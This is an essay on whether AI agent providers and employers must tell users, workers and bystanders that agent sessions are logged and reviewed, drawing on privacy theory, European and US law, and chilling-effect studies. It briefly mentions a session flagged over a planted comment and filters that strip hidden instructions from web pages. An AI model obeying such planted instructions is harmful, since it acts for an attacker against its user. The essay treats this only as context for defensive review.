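In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that information should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. She thinks privacy depends on this rather than on consent. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), she describes these norms by the people involved (the subject, sender and recipient), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent is one possible transmission principle, and others include "in confidence" and "as required by law".

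In the gym case, the sister told our user about her operation, presumably in confidence. The agent log breaks that norm by adding a new recipient, the reviewer. Nissenbaum accepts that such a break can be justified. To decide, she would compare the old and new flows of information by who gains and loses, by general values such as fairness and autonomy, and by the purposes of the setting. A reviewer who sees the message while checking for a break-in is protecting the user's mailbox, including the sister's messages. Once the reviewer has cleared the user, keeping the message for two years is much harder to defend, even if the terms disclose it. For a similar reason, Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, doubts that clearer policies can fix consent. People can't grasp all the relevant facts when they agree, so society needs rules about what companies may collect and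 share.

The theory is less decisive than it looks, because applying it to a new technology requires finding an older setting that resembles the technology. A provider would pick a bank's fraud department, and a privacy campaigner would pick the postal service, which delivers letters without opening them. Diamantis predicted in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that courts applying the theory would tend to side with companies, which have more money and experience to argue for their preferred interpretation.

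Tran and colleagues' findings also pose a problem for it. The recipient, the purpose and the type of conversation had no detectable effect on people's ratings, though participants may have overlooked some details because seven changed at once. Still, the purposes included studying AI's risks to society, so a provider should not assume that users will accept monitoring just because it is for safety.

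The law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that consent would protect people poorly even if they read every policy, because they deal with too many organisations. Also, pieces of data that are harmless separately can be revealing together, and nobody can foresee that harm when agreeing to share each one. With an agent, a year of sessions that includes a gym, a pharmacy and a calendar reveals far more than any single session, and the user accepted the terms before any of them took place. Solove calls this a dilemma because the obvious alternative, letting regulators decide what people may agree to, takes choices away from them.

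Nissenbaum and Solove give good reasons not to use notice to shift responsibility onto users, but publishing policies is still useful because ordinary users are not the only people who read them. Researchers worked through 28 documents on behalf of people who will never read them, and Stanford HAI publicised the results. The researchers could not have compared the companies' terms if those terms had been secret.

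### Secrets a provider could defend in public

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle is incompatible with publicity. He reasoned that if a plan would fail once it became known because everyone would resist it, it probably threatens them with injustice. This test is a thought experiment, so an action can pass it without being made public. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone will know them.

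Applied crudely, Kant's test would condemn a surprise inspection, which also fails if everyone knows the date. David Luban, in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), handles such cases by allowing officials to keep a policy secret if they could publicly defend keeping that kind of policy secret. Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), wants an actual debate about which secrets to allow, and people can't have one unless they know that there is a secret. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that somebody is withholding something and can roughly guess what, and deep when they don't know that there is anything to ask about.

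These writers were writing about governments, and leaving a provider is easier than leaving a country. But a company that can read a customer's email and report her to the police has enough power over her to make the comparison useful.

| If the provider withholds | Contextual integrity | Publicity test | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Users don't know that their information has a new recipient | Fails, since few users would accept hidden readers | Deep |
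| Scope | Users can't judge whether the readers and the retention period fit the purpose | Hard to pass, since hiding these facts adds little safety | Shallow, but users may guess badly |
| Method | Mostly unaffected, since the recipients stay the same | Passes at Luban's higher level | Shallow if the provider names the kinds of behaviour it looks for |
| A case | The user can't object to a particular reading | Passes during an investigation, harder afterwards | Shallow only if users know the policy on telling them |

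Solove's criticism applies mostly to how much the notice covers, because each added detail makes the notice longer and less likely to help the person accepting the terms.

Keeping the flagging method secret is not automatically justified. A provider could openly defend hiding the number of cancellations that causes a flag, but not hiding a rule that flags people who criticise the company. If the provider publishes the kinds of behaviour that cause flags, outsiders can tell these two cases apart while the numbers stay secret.

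The help pages compared earlier don't state whether companies tell users when their sessions are flagged. A user who has heard nothing therefore can't tell whether her sessions are unflagged or the company doesn't notify people. Publishing one sentence about the policy would make this a shallow secret, meaning that users would know the company might not tell them about a flag, without alerting any particular suspect.

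### People who never clicked anything

The sister can't consent to the review of her message, because she doesn't know that an agent opened it, and our user can't consent for her. People who send emails accept that the recipient may show them to others, but the sister took that risk with a person she knows. An agent also differs from a secretary, who would not normally leave a copy with an outside company whose staff might read it because of something odd elsewhere in the mailbox.

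The user's sister has at least as strong a claim as the user to know who may read about her operation, and she gets nothing from the agent. But telling her could intrude further on both sisters' privacy. The provider could take her address from the message, but it would then be searching logs for people to contact, and its email would reveal to her that her sister uses an agent.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people affected by an agent's action may need to know only what the action was, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible, and how to get a correction. This would help the sister if the agent cancelled her membership by mistake, without giving her the rest of our user's log. It would not help with a message that the agent only read. The gym employee is easier to inform. If the agent's email included a notice that an AI sent it and that the provider may store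 replies, the employee could phone instead.

Any notice comes too late for the sister, so she has to be protected by limits on what the provider stores and who can read it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that only Microsoft, of the six companies, described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats, and it described doing so before training, not before safety review. A provider could also hide bystanders' messages in agent logs until a reviewer shows a need for them. In the gym case, the reviewer needs to see the planted comment and the search for a reset code, and could clear our user without reading about her sister's knee.

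## What does the law require users and workers to be told?

Privacy law often requires notice even where it doesn't require consent. The notice required depends on where a person lives and whether they use the agent at home or at work. The most detailed rules apply to employers. Legislators and judges wrote most of them with telephones, cameras and email in mind, so applying them to agent logs takes some guesswork.

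### A sales engineer's messages

The leading European case on reading employees' messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. He had signed a copy of the company's rules, which banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In early July 2007 the company circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed, partly for private internet use, and warned staff that it would monitor and punish misconduct. He signed this notice between 3 and 13 July, and the company started recording his messages on 5 July.

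On 13 July the company showed him charts of his internet use and asked him to explain them. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Within an hour the company produced 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

The Court hears complaints against states, so Bărbulescu had to argue that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A first panel of judges rejected his complaint. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that can rehear important cases, found in his favour by eleven votes to six. It criticised the Romanian courts for not establishing whether the company had told him in advance that it might monitor his messages, or what kind of monitoring to expect.

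National courts should now weigh six factors in such cases:

1. whether the employer gave notice in advance and was clear about the nature of the monitoring;
2. how far the monitoring went, including how long it lasted, how many people saw the results, and whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
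4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results only for its stated aim;
6. whether there were safeguards, especially one that stops the employer from reading content unless it has warned the employee that it might.

An agent log is mostly content, so an employer who logs its employees' agents needs strong reasons and a specific warning. Bărbulescu's employer had told staff that it monitored misconduct, but that was not enough to decide the case in its favour. Relying on a sentence in the staff handbook about "monitoring IT use" is therefore risky. A safer notice would tell employees that the company may view the instructions they give the agent, the screenshots it takes and the emails it reads. An employer is also in a stronger position under the fourth factor if software scans the logs and people open only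 flagged sessions.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a proposed system that logs every session of a code-writing agent in full. A signed record then links the session to the finished code and must name an accountable person by login or email address. This would help a company trace a dangerous change in its code. It would also give the company a full transcript with an employee's name attached, and monitoring of that kind needs the strongest justification under the third factor.

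The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) summarises *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), in which a college collected information about an assistant's calls, emails and internet use without warning her. The Court held that collecting and storing it interfered with her private life, even if nobody used it against her. An employer therefore can't defend a secret log as harmless on the grounds that nobody has opened it.

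In *Libert v. France* (2018), a railway company lawfully opened files on an employee's work computer because he had not properly marked them as private. If he had, French law would have allowed the company to open them only in his presence. Agents make this protection harder to apply because they can open a private file during a work task and copy its contents into a log, which may not keep the label.

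A 2022 case supports Chan's suggestion of recording only which tools an agent used. A Portuguese medical representative knew that his company car contained a GPS tracker, and his employer dismissed him on the basis of its data. The Court found no violation, partly because the Portuguese appeal court had considered only the distances he drove.

### When hidden cameras were acceptable

Two years after *Bărbulescu*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted an employer's use of hidden cameras in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). The manager of a supermarket near Barcelona had found losses of more than €82,000 over five months. He installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits, told the staff about those, and hid others above the tills. Within ten days, the hidden cameras had filmed employees stealing goods or helping others to steal them. The supermarket dismissed fourteen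 people, and five of them took their case to the Court.

The Grand Chamber found no violation of the employees' right to private life. The manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, and the size of the losses suggested that several people were involved, so warning any of them might have defeated the purpose of the surveillance. The cameras covered an area open to the public, and only three people watched the recordings before the employees learned of them. The Court still called the right to information fundamental in employment. It held that only an overriding public or private interest could justify withholding notice, and that the "slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing was not enough.

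If a company has evidence that someone in its sales team is using an agent to copy customer records for a competitor, it could cite *López Ribalda* to argue for secretly logging that team's agents for two weeks. Its argument would be weaker than the supermarket's. The Court pointed out that people expect more privacy in an office than at a till, and a log can also include their correspondence. Ordinary safety review covers everyone indefinitely, without any specific suspicion, so *López Ribalda* offers no good reason to hide its existence.

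The judgment also doesn't establish that the supermarket obeyed Spanish data protection law, which required notice. The Court found no violation partly because the employees could have complained to the data protection agency and chose not to. Polajžar (2023), in *Covert Surveillance at the Workplace and the ECtHR Approach*, warns that covert monitoring which satisfies Article 8 may still breach the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. An employer could therefore be fined in its own country even if the Strasbourg court finds no violation.

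### Notice statutes in three US states and New South Wales

Some legislatures specify what employers must tell their staff, rather than leaving courts to weigh factors. New York's rules are in *Civil Rights Law Section 52-c*, and Delaware's are in the *Employment Practices* chapter of the Delaware Code. In Connecticut, the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) replaced a 1998 statute and took effect on 1 October. In Australia, New South Wales' *Workplace Surveillance Act 2005* goes further than any of these.

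| Place | What the employer must disclose | How and when | Exception for suspected wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | That all calls, emails and internet use may be monitored at any time | In writing on hiring, with the employee's acknowledgement, and on a posted notice | None |
| Delaware | Its monitoring of calls, emails or internet use, or its policy on this | Every day the employee uses the employer's email or internet, or once with acknowledgement | None |
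| Connecticut | The types of monitoring and the specific locations | In advance, on a posted notice | Reasonable grounds to suspect certain misconduct, if monitoring may produce evidence |
| New South Wales | The kind of surveillance, how it works, when it starts, whether it is continuous and how long it will last | In writing, normally 14 days ahead | Only with an official authority for covert surveillance |

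New York and Delaware have no exception for suspected wrongdoing, but a New York employer hardly needs one. It must warn new employees that it may monitor everything at all times, and it can then investigate any of them without further notice. An exception matters more where the notice has to be specific. An employee who reads New York's warning learns nothing about agents, screenshots or who opens the logs.

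New York and Delaware both exempt processes that manage the type or volume of email or internet traffic, don't target a particular person, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A spam filter is the obvious example. Software that strips hidden instructions out of web pages before an agent reads them might also qualify. The exemption would be much harder to apply to a reviewer who opens a named employee's session to check whether she forged a doctor's letter.

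A court might also have to decide whether an agent's browsing is internet usage "of or by an employee" when the browser runs on the provider's computers. The instructions an employee types are more clearly covered, because she sends them herself.

Connecticut's rules fit agents worse, because the statute covers only information that the employer collects on its own premises. An employer can name the corridor where it has put a camera, but it is less clear what location it should name for an agent that runs in a distant data centre while the employee works from home. It is also unclear whether the statute applies to that employee at all. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) still advises employers to check whether chatbots, AI note-takers and performance management platforms require new notices.

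Before the change, Connecticut's notices could be very general. Employers using a sample poster from the Connecticut Department of Labor tick the types of monitoring they may use, including "Computer" and "Camera (including hidden cameras)". An employee who reads it knows that there may be a hidden camera, but not where. The new statute also requires employers to tell people hired from October 2026, in plain language, what misconduct employers may investigate without notice. This makes covert monitoring a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, though a suspect still gets no warning.

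New South Wales has the clearest rule for agents. It defines computer surveillance as using software or other equipment to monitor or record a computer's input, output or other use. This covers an employee's instructions to an agent and the agent's replies. The employer must have a policy on computer surveillance and notify employees of it in a way that makes it reasonable to assume they understand it. Surveillance without the required notice is covert, and it is an offence unless the employer has an authority for it.

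Employers in New South Wales must get this authority from a magistrate. The *Workplace Surveillance Regulation 2022* provides forms for asking a magistrate to change or cancel an authority, and for reporting on its use. According to Sprintlaw's *Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 (NSW) Explained*, authorities are available only in limited circumstances, such as suspected unlawful activity, and come with strict conditions and time limits. In Connecticut, the employer decides whether its own suspicions are reasonable. The magistrate is a better safeguard, because an angry manager is a poor judge of whether his suspicions justify reading someone's mail.

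Even in New South Wales, employers can monitor the use of equipment or resources they pay for, including when staff are off duty. They generally can't use workplace surveillance devices on off-duty staff for anything else. If our user cancelled her gym membership on a Sunday evening through her employer's agent, the employer could lawfully log it if it had given her proper notice.

The state has also begun to regulate the effects of workplace technology. SafeWork NSW's page on the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* describes a duty to ensure that algorithms, AI and similar systems don't endanger workers' health and safety. The NSW Government presented the reform partly as a protection against excessive surveillance. Most of the Act was not yet in force in spring 2026. The duty could limit intrusive logging even if the employer has fully disclosed it, which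 a law that only requires notice can't do.

Penalties in the US states are small, especially for a large company, although many violations could add up. New York and Connecticut can fine an employer up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Delaware charges $100 per violation.

### US wiretap law

Federal wiretap law requires less disclosure than the state notice statutes. The Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, generally forbids intercepting the contents of a communication, but two exceptions probably cover much of providers' logging.

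One exception applies when one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. When our user types an instruction to her agent, the provider can argue that it is a party because she is writing to its service. The other exception lets the staff of a communications service intercept messages in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. Looking for a thief with stolen passwords fits this purpose well, unlike using a flagged session to improve a model. It is also debatable whether every agent product counts as a communications service.

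Courts have mostly applied the Wiretap Act to messages that someone acquires in transit. When the agent opens an email the sister sent last week, it is reading a stored message. A separate federal law covers stored messages and allows access that the account's user has authorised. Neither law gives the sister a right to be told about the log.

The exceptions don't require notice, but notice helps a company prove consent. If an employer tells its staff that it records agent sessions and an employee keeps using the agent, a court may infer that she consented. This standard for consent is much lower than Beauchamp and Faden's.

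California requires everyone involved to consent before somebody records a confidential conversation or reads a message in transit. Lawyers call this two-party consent, even when more than two people are involved. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, so breaking this rule is far more expensive than breaking New York's notice statute.

Several recent suits test how this rule applies to AI. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's call-centre software had monitored and analysed their calls. Google argued that the software was only a tool used by those companies. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, a man without an Otter account alleged that the company's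 AI note-taker had recorded an online meeting he attended and that Otter used such recordings to train its AI. Neither the ruling nor the complaint established that the company had broken the law.

If other courts follow the reasoning in *Ambriz*, a provider that reserves the right to train on flagged sessions takes a greater legal risk than one that can use the log only on a customer's behalf. The risk is greatest for live conversations. Suppose our user's gym accepts cancellations only by phone, and her agent calls an employee in Sacramento. The agent should tell him at the start that it is recording, so he can object or hang up. If it emailed him instead, his claim would be weaker, because courts have often found that people can't expect confidentiality in written online messages they know will leave a record.

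### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies whether people use an agent at home or at work. It covers any information about an identifiable person, even if the provider calls it an engineering record. Berrick notes that this may include an agent's action logs and records of how people interact with it.

The law places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When a controller collects data from the person concerned, Article 13 requires it to tell them at that time who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal ground, who or what kinds of recipients will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. It must also explain the person's rights. Together, these disclosures give notice of existence and most of the notice of scope.

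Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. Companies can also rely on a contract, a legal obligation or, most usefully for safety review, their "legitimate interests". A provider can use this last ground if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the person's own interests don't outweigh that purpose. The GDPR's preamble recognises preventing fraud and protecting networks as possible legitimate interests, so a provider can scan for stolen accounts without asking permission, but it must tell users which interest it is pursuing. Employers usually have to rely on grounds other than consent because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

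Article 14 covers data that a controller gets from someone other than the person the data is about, such as the sister's message in our user's mailbox. The controller must tell her what kind of data it has and where the data came from, normally within a month. But it doesn't have to if contacting her would be impossible, take disproportionate effort, or seriously impair the purpose of using the data. In that case, it must protect her interests in other ways, including by making the information public. A provider with millions of logged emails will probably argue that writing to every sender is disproportionate.

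Article 13 has no such exception for investigations. Its only exception is when the person already has the information, though national laws may limit the duty further. The text therefore gives a provider a stronger basis for not contacting the sister than for hiding the log from our user. This also explains Polajžar's concern about hidden monitoring at work. The European Court of Human Rights can weigh a lack of notice against other factors, but Article 13 makes notice a duty in its own right.

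Notice alone may not make it lawful to keep the sister's data. Details of her operation are health information, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use unless a special exception applies, such as explicit consent or a legal claim. A legitimate interest in safety is not one of these exceptions, so a provider would have to find one that covers a message it didn't ask for.

### The AI Act and platform work

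The EU's AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and it contains little about telling ordinary users that a log exists. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act doesn't define "agent". The rules for an agent depend on what it does. One that screens job applications is high-risk and has to meet the strictest requirements, while one that answers customers' questions is usually subject to lighter transparency rules.

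Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that others can trace how they behaved. Article 19 requires the provider of such a system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. If that organisation is an employer, it must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

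These articles require more logging than disclosure. Workers must be told that a high-risk system will be used on them, but Article 26 doesn't explicitly require telling them who reads its logs. That requirement has to come from the GDPR. An agent that cancels gym memberships probably isn't high-risk, so the Article 26 duty wouldn't cover it.

The software that reviews the agent's logs might be high-risk, however. The Act's high-risk list includes AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. A scanner that only looks for hidden instructions in web pages is unlikely to fit this description, but it probably would if the employer also used it to rank employees by how carefully they supervise their agents. Employers who reuse safety flags in performance reviews could therefore take on new duties, even if they buy no new software.

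The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including these three. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as 2 December 2027 for employment systems. An employer should check the amended timetable before relying on Article 26, but the GDPR's duties to inform apply either way. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents by early 2026, and the technical standard on logging and human oversight was still a working draft.

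The Platform Work Directive is more explicit about monitoring. It requires companies that organise paid work through digital platforms, such as food delivery apps, to tell workers which automated monitoring systems they use, what data and actions the systems track, why, and who receives the data. Companies must provide this information by the worker's first working day. The Directive also bars these systems from processing workers' private conversations, even if workers are told about it.

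Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Directives generally don't bind private companies directly, so a courier whose country missed the deadline may not be able to enforce these rules against a platform yet. An office worker who uses an AI agent usually falls outside the Directive. The Directive is still a useful model for agent logs, because it requires specific notice and also sets limits that apply even when notice is given.

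### Who owes notice to whom

An employer that buys an agent is usually the controller for the work its staff do with it, so the employer has to inform them. The provider is then a processor, which handles data on the employer's instructions. But if the provider also reviews sessions to enforce its own policies, it is deciding on that purpose itself, so it would probably be a controller for the review and owe the employee its own explanation.

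| From whom, to whom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to private user | Article 13 notice | No general federal duty, though California requires notice from many larger companies |
| Employer to employee | Article 13 notice, along with the *Bărbulescu* factors and national employment law | Depends on the state |
| Provider to customer's employee | Article 13 notice for purposes the provider sets itself | Usually left to the employer |
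| Private user to her sister | None | None for a stored email |
| Provider or employer to bystander | Article 14 notice, or public information if contact is disproportionate | Little, except where all parties must consent to a recording |

Notice requirements are weakest for the provider's own review. The New York, Connecticut, Delaware and New South Wales statutes all regulate monitoring by employers. If a provider's contractor opens an employee's session for the provider's own purposes, the employer could argue that it did not do the monitoring. The employee might then receive a careful notice about her employer's compliance export that doesn't mention the contractor. In Europe, the provider could fix this by requiring employers to pass its notice on to their staff, which is also the only practical way to inform them if the provider has no other contact with them.

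Our user owes her sister nothing under the GDPR because the law exempts purely personal and household activities. That exemption doesn't cover the company whose product she uses, so the sister's legal claim is against a provider she has never heard of. If the provider relies on the exception for disproportionate effort, it may notify her only through a web page she has no reason to visit. The gym employee may be told slightly more. The AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, but this rule doesn't require any mention of a log.

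### What may stay secret

The law protects notice of existence better than any other level of notice. The GDPR requires providers and employers to give it, and the workplace statutes require employers to do so. Where the law allows hidden monitoring, it generally requires a specific suspicion, and in New South Wales it also requires a magistrate's approval. The main gap is in the United States, where many employees and private users have no general statutory right to this notice.

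Laws differ more on how much must be disclosed. A European provider must say what it uses the data for, what kinds of people receive the data and how long it keeps the data. A line about keeping its service safe isn't enough. The provider can put these details in its privacy policy, so leaving them out of a help page isn't necessarily a breach. In New York, an employer can comply without disclosing any of these details.

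Providers may keep most of their methods secret. None of the four workplace statutes requires an employer to publish the rule that triggers a flag. The GDPR comes closest. When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, which might include closing an account that someone needs for work, the controller must give meaningful information about the logic involved. European regulators have read this as requiring an explanation of the main criteria but not the full algorithm. The provider might have to disclose that it looks for mass cancellations, but it could keep secret how many trigger a flag.

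These general rules mostly leave open whether a provider must tell a user that a specific action was flagged. A provider that properly describes its logging has not promised to do so. Whether it must tell the user, or must not, depends on separate laws about access to data, account restrictions and criminal investigations.

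## How does knowing about monitoring change what honest users do?

Most of these laws rest on the idea that people are better off knowing about monitoring, but that knowledge may also have what researchers call a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they know or suspect that someone is watching. For example, an honest user who learns that strangers could read her sessions might stop asking her agent to sort the bills from her fertility clinic.

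It is hard to estimate how much a notice would discourage legitimate use, because the best-known studies concern people who discovered monitoring years after it began. People who are told before they start may react differently. Monitoring can also harm people who never hear of it, for instance when a provider wrongly suspends an account.

### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. Public knowledge of the programme changed that month, although the programme itself had existed for years.

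*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether news of US government surveillance put people off reading about terrorism. It covers 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. In a separate survey, 415 people rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so people said they were only moderately likely to avoid the topics.

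Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃*P* + error

*D* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, and *P* counts the months since the leaks. β₂ therefore measures the sudden change in readership, and β₃ measures the change in the monthly trend. Penney also ran the analysis without the article on Hamas, because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its readership.

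| Wikipedia articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% | Turned from rising to falling |
| 30 of these with high sensitivity ratings | 26% | Turned from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant | Continued to fall |
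| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Continued to rise |

The 25 percent drop overstates any chilling effect. Readership of Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 percent in the same month, so the difference is about 10 percentage points. The difference from the security articles was only 7 points, although it grew to 18 when Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. Even a 7-point drop would be large for an encyclopedia that anyone may lawfully read. But a statistically significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another do not establish that the two groups differ.

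The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's careful method but points out that the study counted only desktop visits, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the long decline. The desktop-only count also weakens the comparison with Wikipedia as a whole, for which Penney counted visits from all devices. The shift to phones probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the figures for the security articles presumably came from the same desktop data, and their trend did not change significantly.

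The study later became evidence in a lawsuit the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA. Penney was the Foundation's expert, and the US Department of Justice paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to criticise the analysis. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he found that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked in readership before May 2013, so the leaks could not have caused them to start falling. When he moved the supposed turning point to April or May and used the same model, he found a statistically significant reversal there too.

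He suggested another explanation. After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, many people read about jihad and ammonium nitrate, the chemical reportedly used in the attack. Readership fell as their interest faded, a drop that could be mistaken for an effect of surveillance fears. People also read these articles less in summer, and six of the 15 months after the leaks were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before.

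Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, replaced the unusual April figure for ammonium nitrate with the average of March and May, and still found a drop in June. Together, the 23 articles rated most sensitive also showed a drop. Salzberg had illustrated his case with the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which people had rated among the least sensitive. Penney also compared models with turning points from March to June, and argued that this test disproved the Boston explanation.

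Salzberg's count of peaks is weak evidence, because an article can reach its peak readership during a news event and still lose readers two months later for another reason. His point about timing is stronger, because even if a June turning point fits the data best, the model can't separate the effect of the leaks from that of everything else that happened that month.

The two experts also disagreed about how long any effect lasted. Salzberg collected figures up to November 2018 and found that readership had returned to about its earlier peak in many months from 2015 onwards. But his later figures include people reading on phones, so part of this recovery may come from counting readers the original study missed. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Judge dismisses Wikimedia case against NSA over Upstream surveillance*, the judge noted that Penney's data ended before the Foundation had filed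 its lawsuit. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some readers held back for a while, but not that they did so for years.

### Searches that could cause trouble

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) looked for a similar effect on Google. They followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from a government monitoring list, some were personally embarrassing, and some were simply popular that year. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

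After the leaks, Google's index of search volume fell by roughly 10 percent for terms that people associated with government trouble. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend also fell, but mostly outside the United States. Embarrassing searches have nothing to do with terrorism, so some people seem to have become more careful about private matters in general. Our user might become more careful with her clinic bills if she knew her agent's actions were logged.

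The size of the effect is uncertain. Penney gives Marthews and Tucker's estimate as 5 percent, half the figure in the April 2015 version of their paper. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), written about an earlier version, describes a small but definite change in the United States and none in other countries. It calls the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. Google publishes an index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches, so Marthews and Tucker could not calculate how many searches people gave up.

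Some of those people may have found the information elsewhere. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, grew after the leaks, but by the end of 2013 it had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic. People who avoid a Wikipedia article can also read about the subject in a book. A drop in page views or searches on one service may therefore be larger than the drop in how much people look up overall.

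The same is true of agents. If our user no longer trusts her agent with the clinic's bills, she can sort them herself and lose an hour. The loss would be greater for someone with poor eyesight who relies on an agent to read web pages aloud and fill in forms. For him, avoiding the agent might mean asking a relative to read the clinic's letters, which could be worse for his privacy than a small risk that an employee of the agent's provider will see them.

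Some changes in behaviour are good results of a notice. For example, a user who learns that the agent's actions are logged might disconnect her mailbox but still cancel her gym membership. This is sensible caution, so a provider measuring chilling effects should look at whether people give up the task rather than count every disconnected mailbox as harm.

### Keeping quiet about unpopular opinions

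Experiments can rule out other causes that before-and-after studies can't. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, tested whether thinking about government monitoring makes people hide opinions they believe to be unpopular. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. Some had first read a reminder about surveillance. Participants then answered questions about their own views, the views of other Americans, and whether they would say anything in public.

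People who considered surveillance justified became more willing to speak when they thought most others agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated surveillance reacted the same way, but less strongly. According to Elektor, these two groups made up most of the participants. Those who rejected surveillance did not follow this pattern.

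In Stoycheff's experiment, the people who accepted the reasons for monitoring adapted to it most. This is a problem for providers who hope that explaining safety review will keep honest users from changing what they do. Someone can think review is sensible and still decide not to ask an agent for help with a pamphlet on an unpopular cause.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to agent logging, though. It was small, covered one topic, and recorded only what participants said they would do. They also imagined a public post that their friends would see. An agent session has no such audience, so the fear of standing out probably matters less. A user is more likely to worry about a mistaken flag, a suspended account or an employer reading the log.

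### What doctors promise teenagers

Doctors face a problem much like the provider's. They want patients to speak openly, but they can't honestly promise to keep every secret, because they may have to act if a patient is in serious danger. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) tested how admitting this affects what adolescents are willing to tell a doctor.

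Researchers randomly assigned 562 pupils at three public high schools in California to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised confidentiality with some limits in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

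Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5 percent were willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none. The promises had a larger effect on whether pupils said they would return. After the full promise, 72 percent said they would, compared with 62 percent after the limited promise and 53 percent when the doctor said nothing. Admitting the limits lowered the share willing to return by 10 percentage points compared with an absolute promise, but that share was still 9 points higher than with no promise.

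This trial is the closest parallel to a notice that somebody may read an agent's log, and its result is fairly encouraging. A provider that reviews sessions can't truthfully promise complete confidentiality, so it must choose between a limited promise and silence, and the limited promise did better in the trial.

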